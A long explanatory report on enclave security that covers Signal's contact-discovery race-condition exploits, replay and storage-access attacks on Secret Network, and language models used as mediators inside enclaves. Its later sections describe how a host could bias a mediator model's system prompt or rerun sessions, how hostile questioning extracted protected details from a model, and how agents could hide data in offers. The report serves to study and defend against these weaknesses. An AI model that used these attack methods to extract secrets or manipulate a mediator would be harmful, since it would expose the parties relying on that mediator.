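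The author replied that the first half was about machines in an attacker's hands, and that keeping them in a cloud company's data centre deals with that problem. He accepted that this concentrates power in a few companies, but hoped that POE would let smaller hosting firms vouch for their machines too. He also conceded that it does nothing about governments.

Flashbots adds that everyone who runs an enclave in the cloud already trusts the provider not to tamper with the hardware. An endorsement identifies the company, so users can decide whether to accept it. The argument holds for BuilderNet, but Secret Network's users had not chosen to trust any cloud company before 2025. The change is a real loss for them because they had accepted a design that was supposed to protect their privacy even if operators were dishonest.

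An enclave in a trusted data centre still protects more than the data centre alone, so the commenter's summary goes too far. On an ordinary rented server, an administrator can copy a customer's memory with a few commands, and perhaps nobody will notice. To use an interposer, someone has to get the device past the guards, install it in a live server and retrieve the results, and several people may find out. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, sees its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". *Mind the Gap* also limits trust in the provider to keeping the hardware safe and signing honest certificates, and the provider isn't supposed to see the data.

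How much protection this gives depends on what the provider could gain. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could earn by attacking a customer's enclave. Their argument is convincing for Alice's $250 order, and probably for most business negotiations. *Attestable Audit* notes that cloud companies also often keep the locations of their data centres secret, so an interested party would have trouble finding the machine.

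The argument is weaker if the cloud company is a party to the deal, or if a government compels it to cooperate. The Ritual author notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. He speculates that an authority could combine a cloud provider's access to the machine with keys obtained from the chip maker. It is unclear whether a demand for records could compel this, but the cloud company's endorsement would look the same whether or not the company had given an authority access.

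Custody also doesn't help against attacks that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret that AMD's EPYC Milan server chips use to derive their attestation keys. Someone with enough control over the host's software could do this to a server that never leaves a guarded building, and the owner's endorsement of that server would still be valid. In *Mind the Gap*, a short paper with the same title as the Flashbots article, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) suggest that POE may be enough when contracts bind the companies that run the enclave, the host and the hardware. They see more need for DCEA's additional check on the host's software when those parties are strangers with competing interests.

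## Failures that need no broken hardware

Security updates and custody endorsements both protect the processor, but an enclave on a sound processor in a guarded building can still leak secrets. The host may be able to exploit a mistake in the enclave's program. A user may collect enough permitted answers to work out what the designers wanted to hide. A host that can't decrypt anything can still learn from which data the enclave requests.

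### Two bugs in Signal's contact discovery

Nihal, a researcher with the security group V12, found the two flaws that Signal patched in its enclave code in 2026. According to CyberInsider, both would have let a hostile server operator read the enclave's protected memory, and one would also have let the operator run its own code inside. Both were race conditions, errors that appear only when two operations overlap in the wrong way.

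Signal divides its database into shards, each of which should have a single worker, because two would interfere with each other. One flaw was that the enclave didn't check that the host, which starts the workers, started only one per shard. By starting two and controlling their timing, a hostile host could make the enclave write data into memory that it had already freed and reused for something else. V12 turned these misplaced writes into a way to read any part of the enclave's memory.

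The other flaw concerned client objects, the enclave's records of connected users. The attack worked like this:

1. The enclave checks that a client object is valid.
2. The host pauses the enclave before it can mark the object as in use.
3. The host gets the object freed and puts its own data in the same place.
4. The enclave resumes and uses the replacement as if it had checked it.

The replacement could change function pointers, the addresses a program uses to find the code it runs next. This gave V12 control of what the enclave executed.

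On an ordinary server, an attacker would need luck to hit the brief gap between steps 1 and 4. An enclave's host controls the operating system, so it can stop the program in that gap. *SGXonerated*, a study by Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues of blockchains that use enclaves, notes that a tool called SGX-Step lets a host control an enclave one instruction at a time. Reviewers therefore can't dismiss such a bug in enclave code as nearly impossible to trigger, as they might on an ordinary server.

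V12 tested working exploits on SGX hardware that matched Signal's machines in Azure. Each flaw let it extract the 32-byte private key that the enclave uses to set up encrypted connections. A host with that key could pose as the enclave and decrypt the address books that users sent. V12's tests don't show that anyone did this to real users.

Signal's enclave now itself enforces the limit of one worker per shard, and it checks and marks a client object in one indivisible step. The old code relied in both cases on the host to behave correctly between two operations.

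Enclave software from other developers has had similar problems. In *Sigy*, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2025) had the host send an enclave fake notices of hardware events. The program inside then ran its handler for that event at a moment its developer hadn't planned for, which corrupted its data. Seven software packages for running programs in SGX were vulnerable, including Gramine, which Flashbots had used for its first enclave builder. The researchers used the attack to extract secrets from two common web servers and corrupt the results of data-analysis programs.

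### Why attestation accepted the flawed code

In 2017 moxie0 wanted clients to be able to verify that Signal's servers were running the code they wanted. Attestation did this correctly throughout, but the program Signal had published was itself flawed. Its measurement matched, so the app sent the user's contacts. A measurement identifies a program, but someone still has to read the program to find out whether it is safe.

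Exploiting the bugs wouldn't have changed the measurement either, because SGX had already computed it. The host would also have held the key that the attested enclave used for its connections, so an app could have made every check described in the first section and still sent its contacts to an impostor.

Publishing the code helped V12 find the bugs, and could have helped an attacker do the same. But if Signal had kept the code secret, users would have depended on Signal's own staff to find the bugs.

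CyberInsider says users don't need to take any specific steps, because Signal fixed its servers. The server fix is enough if the operator is honest, but V12's attacks assume a hostile operator, who could restart the old enclave. Its attestation quote would still be genuine, so only an app that had stopped accepting the old measurement would refuse to connect. To fix a mediator bug completely, developers therefore have to update what clients accept as well as what the server runs.

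### Finding users by submitting every number

Contact discovery lets users look up the numbers of people they don't know, which is another weakness that Signal can't remove by correcting the code. Hagen and colleagues used it to crawl Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram. TU Darmstadt's *How WhatsApp, Signal & Co Threaten Privacy* (2020) presents these attacks as a practical threat to messenger users, and a press release on the study says they needed very few resources.

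Five years later, researchers did this to WhatsApp on a far larger scale, in a study whose title refers to "Enumerating Three Billion Accounts" (SBA Research, 2025). If WhatsApp has three billion accounts among the world's 118 billion possible mobile numbers, about one random guess in 40 finds an account. An enclave would not have stopped the crawl, because the researchers only needed answers that the service gives to any user.

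An enclave can even make crawling harder to detect. Signal's servers can't read the submitted numbers, so they can't distinguish an address book from a block of consecutive numbers. They can still limit how many numbers each account looks up. If a crawler has k accounts, each with a daily limit of L numbers, then going through N numbers takes

N ÷ (k × L) days.

The limits in this table are invented, but the totals are Hagen and colleagues' counts of possible mobile numbers:

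| Accounts | Daily limit per account | 506 million US numbers | 118 billion numbers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 101 days | 65 years |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2.8 years | 646 years |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 days | 6.5 years |

If Signal cuts its limit on contact lookups tenfold, a crawl takes ten times as long, but a crawler can cancel that out by using ten times as many accounts. Signal also can't set a very low limit for new users, who need to look up a whole address book of perhaps 5,000 contacts.

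Address books change slowly, so a service could allow a large first lookup and far fewer new numbers after that. With 5,000 numbers on the first day and 50 on each later day, an account could check 9,950 numbers in 100 days, compared with 500,000 under a constant limit of 5,000 a day. To apply this rule, the service must keep some trace of earlier lookups so that it can recognise numbers the user has already checked.

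Signal also lets users turn off discovery by phone number. Lookups then show their number as unregistered, however many accounts a crawler uses. Friends can't find them by number either and need their username. A separate setting hides a user's number from the people they chat with, but it doesn't stop lookups.

Other outputs that look harmless can also reveal private information when collected together. SBA Research reports that the same researchers had earlier sent WhatsApp users silent messages and used the delivery receipts to infer when those users were active. A long series of receipts can show someone's daily routine, even though a single receipt reveals very little.

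A mediator in a negotiation has the same problem. In the first section, a buyer who would pay 120 learned only whether a deal was possible. Now suppose the seller's lowest price is a whole number from 1 to 128, and the buyer may ask repeatedly with different offers. If the lowest price is 100, the buyer can try 64, 96, 112, 104, 100, 98 and 99 and get the answers no, no, yes, yes, yes, no and no, which leaves only 100. Each answer halves the possibilities, so seven questions are always enough to find the price.

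The mediator could answer once and record that it has done so. But a host that helps the buyer could restart the enclave and give it a copy of the record from before the answer, so the buyer could ask again. Secret Network's contracts were vulnerable to this kind of attack until 2023.

### What a host learns from storage requests

Jean-Louis and colleagues reviewed the code of four blockchains that run contracts in enclaves: Secret Network, Oasis, Phala and Obscuro, a privacy network built on top of Ethereum. They assumed that the processor worked as promised and that the attacker controlled only the software around the enclave. Only Secret Network had private contracts in regular use. Its most popular private tokens were together worth about $20 million and had about 45,000 distinct senders.

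A private token contract on Secret Network keeps each account's balance in a separate record. The records are too large to stay in the enclave, so the host stores them encrypted. When the contract needs a balance, the enclave requests the record from the host by its encrypted name. That name has to stay the same, or the host couldn't find the record.

To process a payment, the contract reads its own status, then the sender's balance, and then the receiver's. Suppose the host logs the requests for two payments:

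| Public sender | Records requested |
|---|---|
| Bob | status, 3D, 71 |
| Alice | status, 9E, 3D |

The sender of every payment is public, so 3D must be Bob's balance, and Alice must have paid Bob. The host has identified a receiver whom the network is supposed to hide. With more payments, it can build a record of who pays whom.

Jean-Louis and colleagues did this by adding print statements to the software outside the enclave. They confirmed it on Secret Network's public test network with payments between their own accounts. Secret Network's developers had encrypted the records but left the requests for them visible. Signal's engineers worked hard to close the same leak with an oblivious lookup.

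### Re-running a contract on altered data

Storage requests show who received a payment but not how much they received. To find the amounts, Jean-Louis and colleagues reran contracts on data they chose. This worked because Secret Network's enclaves didn't check that a transaction had made it into a block or that the stored data was current. The official software outside the enclave respected both conditions, but a host could change it.

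The enclave accepted any earlier value of a record in place of the current one, or an empty value, so the host could save a set of records, run a transaction, see whether it succeeded, and restore the records to try again. The host still couldn't forge a balance, because it didn't have the encryption key, or copy Alice's balance into Bob's record, because the encryption tied each value to one record.

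In a small example of the balance attack, a token contract can't store a balance above 15 and refuses any transfer that would create one. Carol runs a node and wants to know Bob's balance, which is 5. In her local copy of the records, Carol has 15 tokens. She tries sending Bob different amounts and restores both balances after each attempt.

| Carol sends | Contract's response | What Carol learns about Bob's balance |
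|---|---|---|
| 8 | Accepts, since 5 + 8 = 13 | It is 7 or less |
| 12 | Refuses, since 5 + 12 = 17 | It is 4 or more |
| 10 | Accepts, since 5 + 10 = 15 | It is 5 or less |
| 11 | Refuses, since 5 + 11 = 16 | It is 5 or more |

Bob's balance must be 5. Carol never decrypted it, and Bob won't notice anything because no transfer reached the network.

Secret Network's tokens store balances as 128-bit numbers, so the search takes about 128 attempts. Jean-Louis and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per attempt for a similar attack. At that speed, Carol would need about 51 seconds.

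Carol doesn't have to own 15 tokens. If she has 1 token in one account and none in another, she can create the rest in her local copy:

1. She sends the token from her first account to her second.
2. She restores the old record of the first account, so each account now holds 1.
3. She sends the second account's token back, and the first account holds 2.

Repeating these steps takes her to 4, then 8, then the maximum of 15. The extra tokens exist only on her own machine. She can't spend them because other validators would reject them, but she can use them to test Bob's balance.

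She can find the size of Alice's payment in much the same way. In her copy, she empties Alice's account, sends it a test amount, and runs Alice's encrypted payment. The payment succeeds only if the test amount is at least as large. The method also works on old payments, because the software that rejects repeated transactions ran outside the enclave too.

The same trick weakened two exchanges on Secret Network, SiennaSwap and SecretSwap, which claimed to resist front-running. On the public exchange in the first section, a bot could read Alice's minimum and work out how much to spend ahead of her. On Secret Network her order was encrypted, but a validator could place its own test purchases ahead of her order until her order failed. Secret Network added a block every six or seven seconds, which left time for about 17 attempts, enough to search a range of about $1,300 to the nearest cent.

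Jean-Louis and colleagues considered these attacks easier than the one based on ÆPIC Leak. Anyone who ran a node could carry them out, even on a rented cloud machine, without a deposit or a vulnerable processor. Secret Network's documentation had listed re-running transactions under the heading "Theoretical Attacks". The researchers tested their method on private copies of the network and on its public test network, and did not probe live users' balances.

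### Which platforms had the flaws, and what they fixed

The table gives the situation that Jean-Louis and colleagues describe, including the first fixes:

| | What storage requests reveal | Protection against re-running transactions | Protection against old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Network | The exact record | None at first, added after the researchers' report | None |
| Oasis | The exact record | Yes | Yes |
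| Obscuro | A 4-kilobyte block | Planned | Planned |
| Phala | A 4-kilobyte page | Yes | Yes, except for outside databases |

If each account takes up 64 bytes, a 4-kilobyte block holds 64 accounts, and the host can't tell which one the contract accessed. But the same 64 accounts always appear together, so outside knowledge about some of them makes the others easier to identify.

In 2023, Secret Network fixed the flaw that let an attacker re-run transactions. Its enclaves now check for themselves that the validators have agreed on a block before running its transactions, so Carol can no longer test transfers that she never publishes. When Jean-Louis and colleagues wrote, however, the enclaves still didn't check stored data against the latest block, so a host could keep supplying old records. The researchers left open how much a host could learn that way.

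The fix also couldn't fully protect old payments, because a node that had registered before the upgrade could keep the old software and continue to analyse them, much as someone with a copy of the sealed seed could after the 2022 break. The researchers had such a node and erased its key.

To hide the receiver, Secret Network let wallets add decoys. The contract reads and rewrites the balances of several other accounts along with the receiver's, and changes only the right one. With nine decoys, a host that knows nothing else has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing the receiver. Several things can improve its chances:

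- Some accounts, such as an exchange's, receive many more payments than others. If the wallet picks decoys at random, a busy account on the list is more likely to be the real receiver.
- An attacker can fill the pool of possible decoys with its own accounts. The most popular token had about 36,000 addresses. Jean-Louis and colleagues calculated that adding 10,000 would cost about $53 in fees and let the attacker rule out about a fifth of the decoys.
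- If Alice pays Bob every month and her wallet picks new decoys each time, Bob will probably soon be the only account that appears on every list.

A wallet can add more decoys, but this raises the user's fees. The developers acknowledged that the method depends on choosing decoys well, but they had not yet given guidance on how to choose them.

Oblivious RAM would hide the requests properly, but it works poorly on a blockchain. Secret Network's users check their balances by asking a single node, which is quick and doesn't involve the other nodes. Path ORAM moves data even when only reading a record, and the nodes' databases have to stay identical, so every balance check would have to become a transaction. The developers said they saw "no clear path forward".

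A mediator that doesn't use a blockchain needs another way to detect old data. Jean-Louis and colleagues note that current enclaves lack a reliable built-in counter that survives a restart. Some designs, such as ROTE and Narrator, have a group of enclaves on other machines keep a record of the latest version. With Narrator, an enclave reports each change to the group before releasing the result. In the negotiation example, the group would have a record that the buyer had already received an answer, so restoring an old file would no longer help. The mediator then depends on enough of those machines staying online and following the protocol.

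### ODYSSEY, a design that limits who runs each transaction

*ODYSSEY* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for consortium blockchains, which known organisations run together, that reduces the number of hosts able to watch a transaction. The paper reviews four other systems that use enclaves and finds that in all four, a host could learn something from the execution pattern.

One example is an auction contract that compares each new bid with the highest so far and stores the new one if it is higher. If the host can tell from memory accesses whether the contract stored a bid, it knows whether that bid took the lead, even though the bids stay encrypted. If it can also re-run the contract, it can raise its own test bid step by step until it just beats the leader.

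In ODYSSEY, each client names the nodes it trusts to run its transactions. A transaction then goes through these steps:

1. The client encrypts it and sends it to the network.
2. The nodes agree on its place in the order, which nobody can change afterwards.
3. Only the client's chosen nodes run it in their enclaves.
4. The other nodes receive the result and accept it without running the transaction again.

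Because the order is final before anything runs, a host can't test transactions in different orders and choose the best one. Secret Network's validators also agreed on a block before running its transactions, but until 2023 a host could skip that step. This suggests that fixing the order first protects users only if the enclave itself checks the order.

Yang and colleagues also judge Oasis more harshly than Jean-Louis and colleagues do. An Oasis enclave runs a transaction before the network has confirmed it, but withholds the key to the results until then. Jean-Louis and colleagues count this as protection against re-running. Yang and colleagues object that a host may learn enough by watching the enclave's memory accesses during the run, without decrypting the results. Withholding the key protects only the output, so the objection seems right for any contract whose memory accesses depend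 on secrets.

In a test with three nodes on a wide-area network, ODYSSEY handled about 4,000 transactions a second, with a delay of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. It was slower than the ordinary blockchain software it is based on, partly because of AMD's enclaves and partly because the chosen nodes must send their results to the others. Yang and colleagues did not compare it with other enclave blockchains, most of which use different hardware.

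Clients also depend on the nodes they choose. A node could refuse to run a transaction and hold up everything that depends on it, so ODYSSEY includes a procedure for detecting this and recovering. In an auction, a bidder might choose a node it controls and watch how the contract handles its own bid. Delegation protects clients from nodes they didn't choose, but it may give less protection to data that competing clients share.

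The larger risk is to correctness. Secret Network's balances stayed safe in 2022 because every validator ran every transaction. In ODYSSEY, the other nodes trust the enclave on a chosen node instead of repeating its work. Yang and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure, but the physical attacks of 2025 also affected AMD's enclaves. Someone who broke the chosen node's enclave might be able to falsify a result, and the other nodes would accept it.

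## What changes when the mediator is a language model

A programmer can write a rule for matching phone numbers or dividing a refund, but nobody can write a comparable rule for deciding what an invention is worth or whether two research groups are pursuing the same idea. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting a language model in the enclave to make such judgements. WhatsApp already runs a language model in an enclave to summarise users' messages.

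### Selling an idea without giving it away

An investor won't pay for an invention without knowing what it is, but an investor who knows what it is can use it without paying. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, suggest solving this with AI agents that negotiate inside an enclave. (The name combines AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.) Miller's affiliations include Flashbots, and the paper credits front-running on blockchains as a major inspiration. A sale would go like this:

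1. The inventor describes the invention to one agent, and the investor gives the other a budget.
2. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, which assesses it.
3. The agents bargain over the price, and either can walk away.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes the session.

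Let ω be the invention's value with the investor's backing, and α the fraction of it that the inventor could earn alone. Without an enclave, the inventor says nothing and earns αω, and the investor gets nothing. In the enclave, the agents split the extra value equally, so the price is

P = αω + (1 − α)ω ÷ 2 = (1 + α)ω ÷ 2.

If an invention is worth $1 million and the inventor could earn $400,000 of that on their own, the price is $700,000, which leaves each side $300,000 better off.

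Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the enclave is secure enough for ω, the only stable outcome is full disclosure and a sale at this price. They also consider cryptographic proofs of selected facts, but a buyer would have to know which facts to ask about. In their example, a buyer looking for a forklift unknowingly pays for an elephant, because the proof shows only that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol.

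The arrangement can still work if the agents make some mistakes. The budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. But the paper assumes that mistakes don't get larger as inventions get more complicated, which seems optimistic. An enclave also can't stop an inventor from lying about test results, or an opponent from talking an agent into revealing a secret.

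### How secure the enclave has to be

The theorem doesn't require a perfect enclave. It requires that whoever runs the machine would expect to lose by breaking into it. If one company runs it, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is C, the invention is safe when

(1 − p)ω ≤ pC, or ω ≤ pC ÷ (1 − p).

With a penalty of $10 million, the limit depends heavily on p:

| Chance of detection | Largest invention the enclave can protect |
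|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million |
| 10% | $1.1 million |
| 1% | $101,000 |

An inventor with something more valuable would disclose only part of it. Stephenson and colleagues also suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that several providers would have to collude to expose it.

They expect some chance of detection because a break-in may leave traces in the machine's logs or microcode. No one has established who else took Secret Network's seed, which suggests that this chance can be very low. The penalty also matters only if the victim can identify the operator. The paper recommends adding proof that the machine is in a cloud data centre, which would help with both problems.

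### Do agents disclose more when they are safe?

The inventor gains nothing from a secure enclave if the agent inside it refuses to discuss the invention. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten language models as the inventor's agent, with ten inventions and 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
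|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It was in an enclave, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was in an enclave, and attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was in an enclave, but attestation failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim accounted for most of the effect on disclosure, and proof added almost nothing on average, though results varied widely between models. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate under NDAI rules formed fewer and weaker alliances than those that couldn't.

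Bottazzi and Park simulated the attestation and ran everything outside enclaves, partly because nobody could have read and scored the replies inside a real enclave. A low score may also reflect general caution rather than distrust of the enclave.

The agent is probably the wrong place for this check, because it receives only a line of text with the result, and whoever controls its prompt can write that line. The inventor's own software can verify the quote before sending the invention, as Signal's app does before sending contacts. The agent then only has to follow an instruction to disclose.

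### An agreed model in place of cryptography

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general proposal, in which the parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. Two research groups could submit their lists of projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could ask whether a company stores customer data unsafely and receive "YES" or "NO" without seeing the company's code.

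The model has to be good enough at the task and keep nothing from one session to the next. The parties also need to verify that information can leave only by the agreed route. An enclave is the practical way to provide this today, although the paper also describes a hypothetical dedicated chip inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

To do without a mediator, cryptographers first have to express the mediator's task as a circuit of simple operations. This works well for comparing two numbers, but deciding whether two research projects are too similar would require a circuit that contains an entire language model. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a cryptographic method that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. They put the slowdown from running a model in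 an enclave at less than 7%.

A language model offers a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic protocol, which comes with a proof that it computes the right function, because the model may get the answer wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a network's points had been coloured so that no two neighbours matched, and it was right only 35% of the time. Models have improved a lot since, but the researchers' remedy is still sensible. They suggest having the model write a program and running that in a separate enclave, since Gemini wrote correct code for the check more often than it answered correctly itself.

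Duddu and He built a working prototype for several parties, using TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU). It answers questions about a private document, searches a private database, and finds what several private collections have in common. With the last of these, banks could learn that they had all seen shell companies, for example, without naming any customers. A second model checks every answer for protected details and rewrites it if necessary. A normal answer takes 2 to 3 seconds, the check adds 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite adds another 29.4, a delay that would hardly matter in a business negotiation.

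### WhatsApp's Private Processing

The AI services that have reached the public do something simpler. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced an optional system that lets users apply AI to their encrypted messages. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, describe how it summarises a chat:

1. The user taps a button. The app obtains an anonymous token, which limits how often it can use the service.
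2. The app sends the encrypted messages through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so that Meta doesn't see who is asking.
3. A program in an AMD enclave receives the messages, after the app has checked its attestation.
4. That program passes them to Llama 3 8B, a language model running in a second enclave with an NVIDIA GPU.
5. A model in a third enclave checks that the summary meets Meta's standards, and the app receives the result.

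Meta commissioned two audits before launch. Bakos Lang and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28, eight of them severe. Heise's *Writing Help* adds these to get 49, but the audits overlap. For instance, both found that the app didn't check the processor's security version against AMD's certificate.

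Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most serious problems. The enclave loaded some settings after the processor had measured the code. Someone at Meta could have used one of them to load a malicious library that copied every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. The attestation also contained no random number from the app, so an attacker who broke one enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

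Neither problem has anything to do with AI. Including a random number is a standard step in attestation, and Meta's engineers had left it out despite having far more resources than most companies. A team that builds a negotiation service should expect to make similar mistakes.

The physical attacks of 2025 are a particular problem for WhatsApp because its enclave is supposed to protect users' messages from Meta, which has physical access to the devices. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks improbable if the app accepted only devices that Meta owned, but that check guards only against outsiders with forged quotes. Signal at least rents its enclaves from a separate company.

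Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are comparable services. NCC Group lists a 2025 review of Google's service among its reports. All of them protect one user's data from the company that provides the AI. A chat summary can safely contain anything from the chat because the recipient could already read it. A mediator between two companies has to decide what each may learn about the other, and these services provide no experience with that decision.

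### What the parties have to verify besides the code

With contact discovery, a client checks one measurement of one program. A language model's behaviour also depends on things that an ordinary measurement of the software may not cover:

| Item | What a dishonest host could do if nobody checked it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers learned in training | Substitute a model that favours one party |
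| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | Add a sentence telling it to prefer the buyer's figures |
| Sampling settings, which control randomness | Rerun the session until the answer suits the host |
| Tools and network access | Let the model send a secret to an outside server |
| Output filter | Switch it off |
| GPU | Use one that doesn't protect the data |

A language model's output can vary between runs, so a host could rerun a session until it gets the result it wants, a problem that Signal's contact discovery doesn't have. Suppose a model proposes a price that favours the seller in one run out of five. A host working for the seller could run the session ten times and get at least one such price with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. The parties can prevent this by each contributing to the random seed before the session, so that a rerun produces the same output.

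Duddu and He's prototype computes a hash of the weights at startup, which takes about a minute. After each answer, it signs a record that ties together the weights, the prompt, the inputs and the output. Signing adds less than 0.2% to the running time. Sampling settings aren't in the record, so the measured code has to fix them.

WhatsApp's app checks signed hashes of the models and prompts, but outsiders can inspect the originals only under a confidentiality agreement. This may be enough for summaries, but two parties negotiating through a model would both need to read its prompt, since one biased sentence in it could decide the outcome.

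### Borrowed GPU attestation

Large models need GPUs, which have their own attestation. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the NVIDIA driver in the enclave sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and checks its identity through an NVIDIA service. NVIDIA doesn't publicly document how this attestation works. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp servers running the models didn't verify the GPU attestation, and rated this as severe.

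TEE.fail showed that the check can fail even when software performs it. Chuang and colleagues attacked two applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any enclave.

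The GPU's attestation in this attack was genuine, but it showed only that a real, protected GPU existed somewhere. The client relies on the software in the TDX machine to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work, and the researchers had forged the quote for that software. So a client can't treat the GPU's attestation as an independent safeguard if the processor's attestation is in doubt.

Shumailov and colleagues note that the H100 and H200 GPUs don't encrypt their own memory. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that if a model is spread over several GPUs, data may cross the link between them unencrypted. WhatsApp avoids using that link by choosing a model small enough for one GPU, but a mediator that needed a much larger model might need several.

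### Proving which model produced an answer

Attestation normally describes how a machine started. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker could change the weights after the measurement, or divert a request to a smaller model on the same machine. V12's attacks on Signal exploited the same gap between what the processor had measured and what the enclave later did. Duddu and He's signed records may not help, because the script that signs them runs in the same virtual machine, and an attacker who controlled that machine could presumably sign false records.

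Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, EVOLVE, monitors the program while it runs. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the software so that nearly every memory write, and every jump to an address computed at run time, goes through a small monitor. When a client requests a particular model, the monitor sets a flag to 1. If any code that isn't part of that model's operation tries to change the answer, the flag drops to 0. The final attestation covers the input, the output and the flag.

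Requests took 1.07 times as long with a decision tree and 2.13 times as long with a small neural network. Both programs are tiny compared with a language model, so we can't infer much from these figures about the slowdown for a mediator. EVOLVE also relies on the processor being sound and doesn't address physical attacks.

### Five differences from a fixed program

The table compares contact lookup and BuilderNet's refund rule with a language model. The last column shows how far the experience with deployed enclaves applies to a model.

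| Question | Fixed program | Language model | Deployed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parties specify the permitted output? | Yes, with a formula | They can specify its format but not its meaning | Transfers in part |
| Can they audit the code? | Yes | They can audit the software around the model, but not the weights | Transfers in part |
| Does memory use reveal data? | Yes, unless the program is oblivious | Yes, and the answer's length can too | Transfers |
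| What persists after a session? | Whatever the program stores | The same, if the weights are frozen | Transfers |
| How can they limit bulk queries? | By counting them | Counting doesn't show how much each one reveals | Silent |

Flashbots restricts the channels through which searchers' bots can send data out. The same approach works for a model that may answer only yes or no, because each answer reveals at most one bit. Free text can reveal far more. Duddu and He's prototype generates 48 tokens for a single question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, those can carry up to 48 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 797 bits, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys.

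*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) puts a simple program between two negotiating agents. The program rejects any message that doesn't fit an agreed format or that breaks a rule, for example by revealing a bid too early. An agent could still hide information in a valid offer, such as in the last three digits of $104,317, so the program should also round the numbers.

For free text, the parties depend on another model to recognise a leak. Under hostile questioning, one of Duddu and He's models gave away protected details every time without defences, and 3% of the time with special training and a second model filtering its answers. The true rate with defences may be higher, because the test counted only details that a detection program had marked in advance, such as names, places and dates. The researchers also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to judge whether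 a reworded secret had got through, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the filter.

The audits of WhatsApp show that outsiders can review the software around a model much as V12 reviewed Signal's. But Llama 3 8B consists of about 8 billion numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how it would treat a particular seller. The parties have to test it, and a test may miss a bias that appears only after a certain phrase. If the model's weights are public, both sides can run their own tests, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that an opponent can also search privately for inputs that fool the model.

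Memory access is a more familiar problem. Trail of Bits noted that WhatsApp's model might leak data through the processor's cache while splitting text into tokens, and that the size of its answers was visible. Duddu and He hide the length by always generating the same number of tokens. Their prototype searches a database by having the model read every record, much like Signal's 2017 scan. An observer's chance of picking out the relevant record fell from 63% to 5%. But the model takes 2 to 3 seconds per record, so a search of 100,000 records would take two to four days. Path ORAM could fetch individual records here too, but the program would first have to identify which ones to give the model.

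A model's weights don't change when it answers a question, so a mediator can begin every session from the same state. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no user data left over after WhatsApp's service processed a request. But Shumailov and colleagues report that the H100 and H200 GPUs have no mechanism that guarantees a clean state, so operators may have to switch the power off and on.

Signal can limit lookups because it knows roughly how many phone numbers exist. WhatsApp's tokens limit how often people use the service, but its users only ask about their own chats. Neither company has had to decide how many differently worded questions a buyer may ask about a seller's secrets. If each hostile question had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. The NDAI design avoids much of this risk by letting the agents question each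 other freely inside the enclave and releasing only the final result. For this to work, the host must be unable to restart the session from an old copy.
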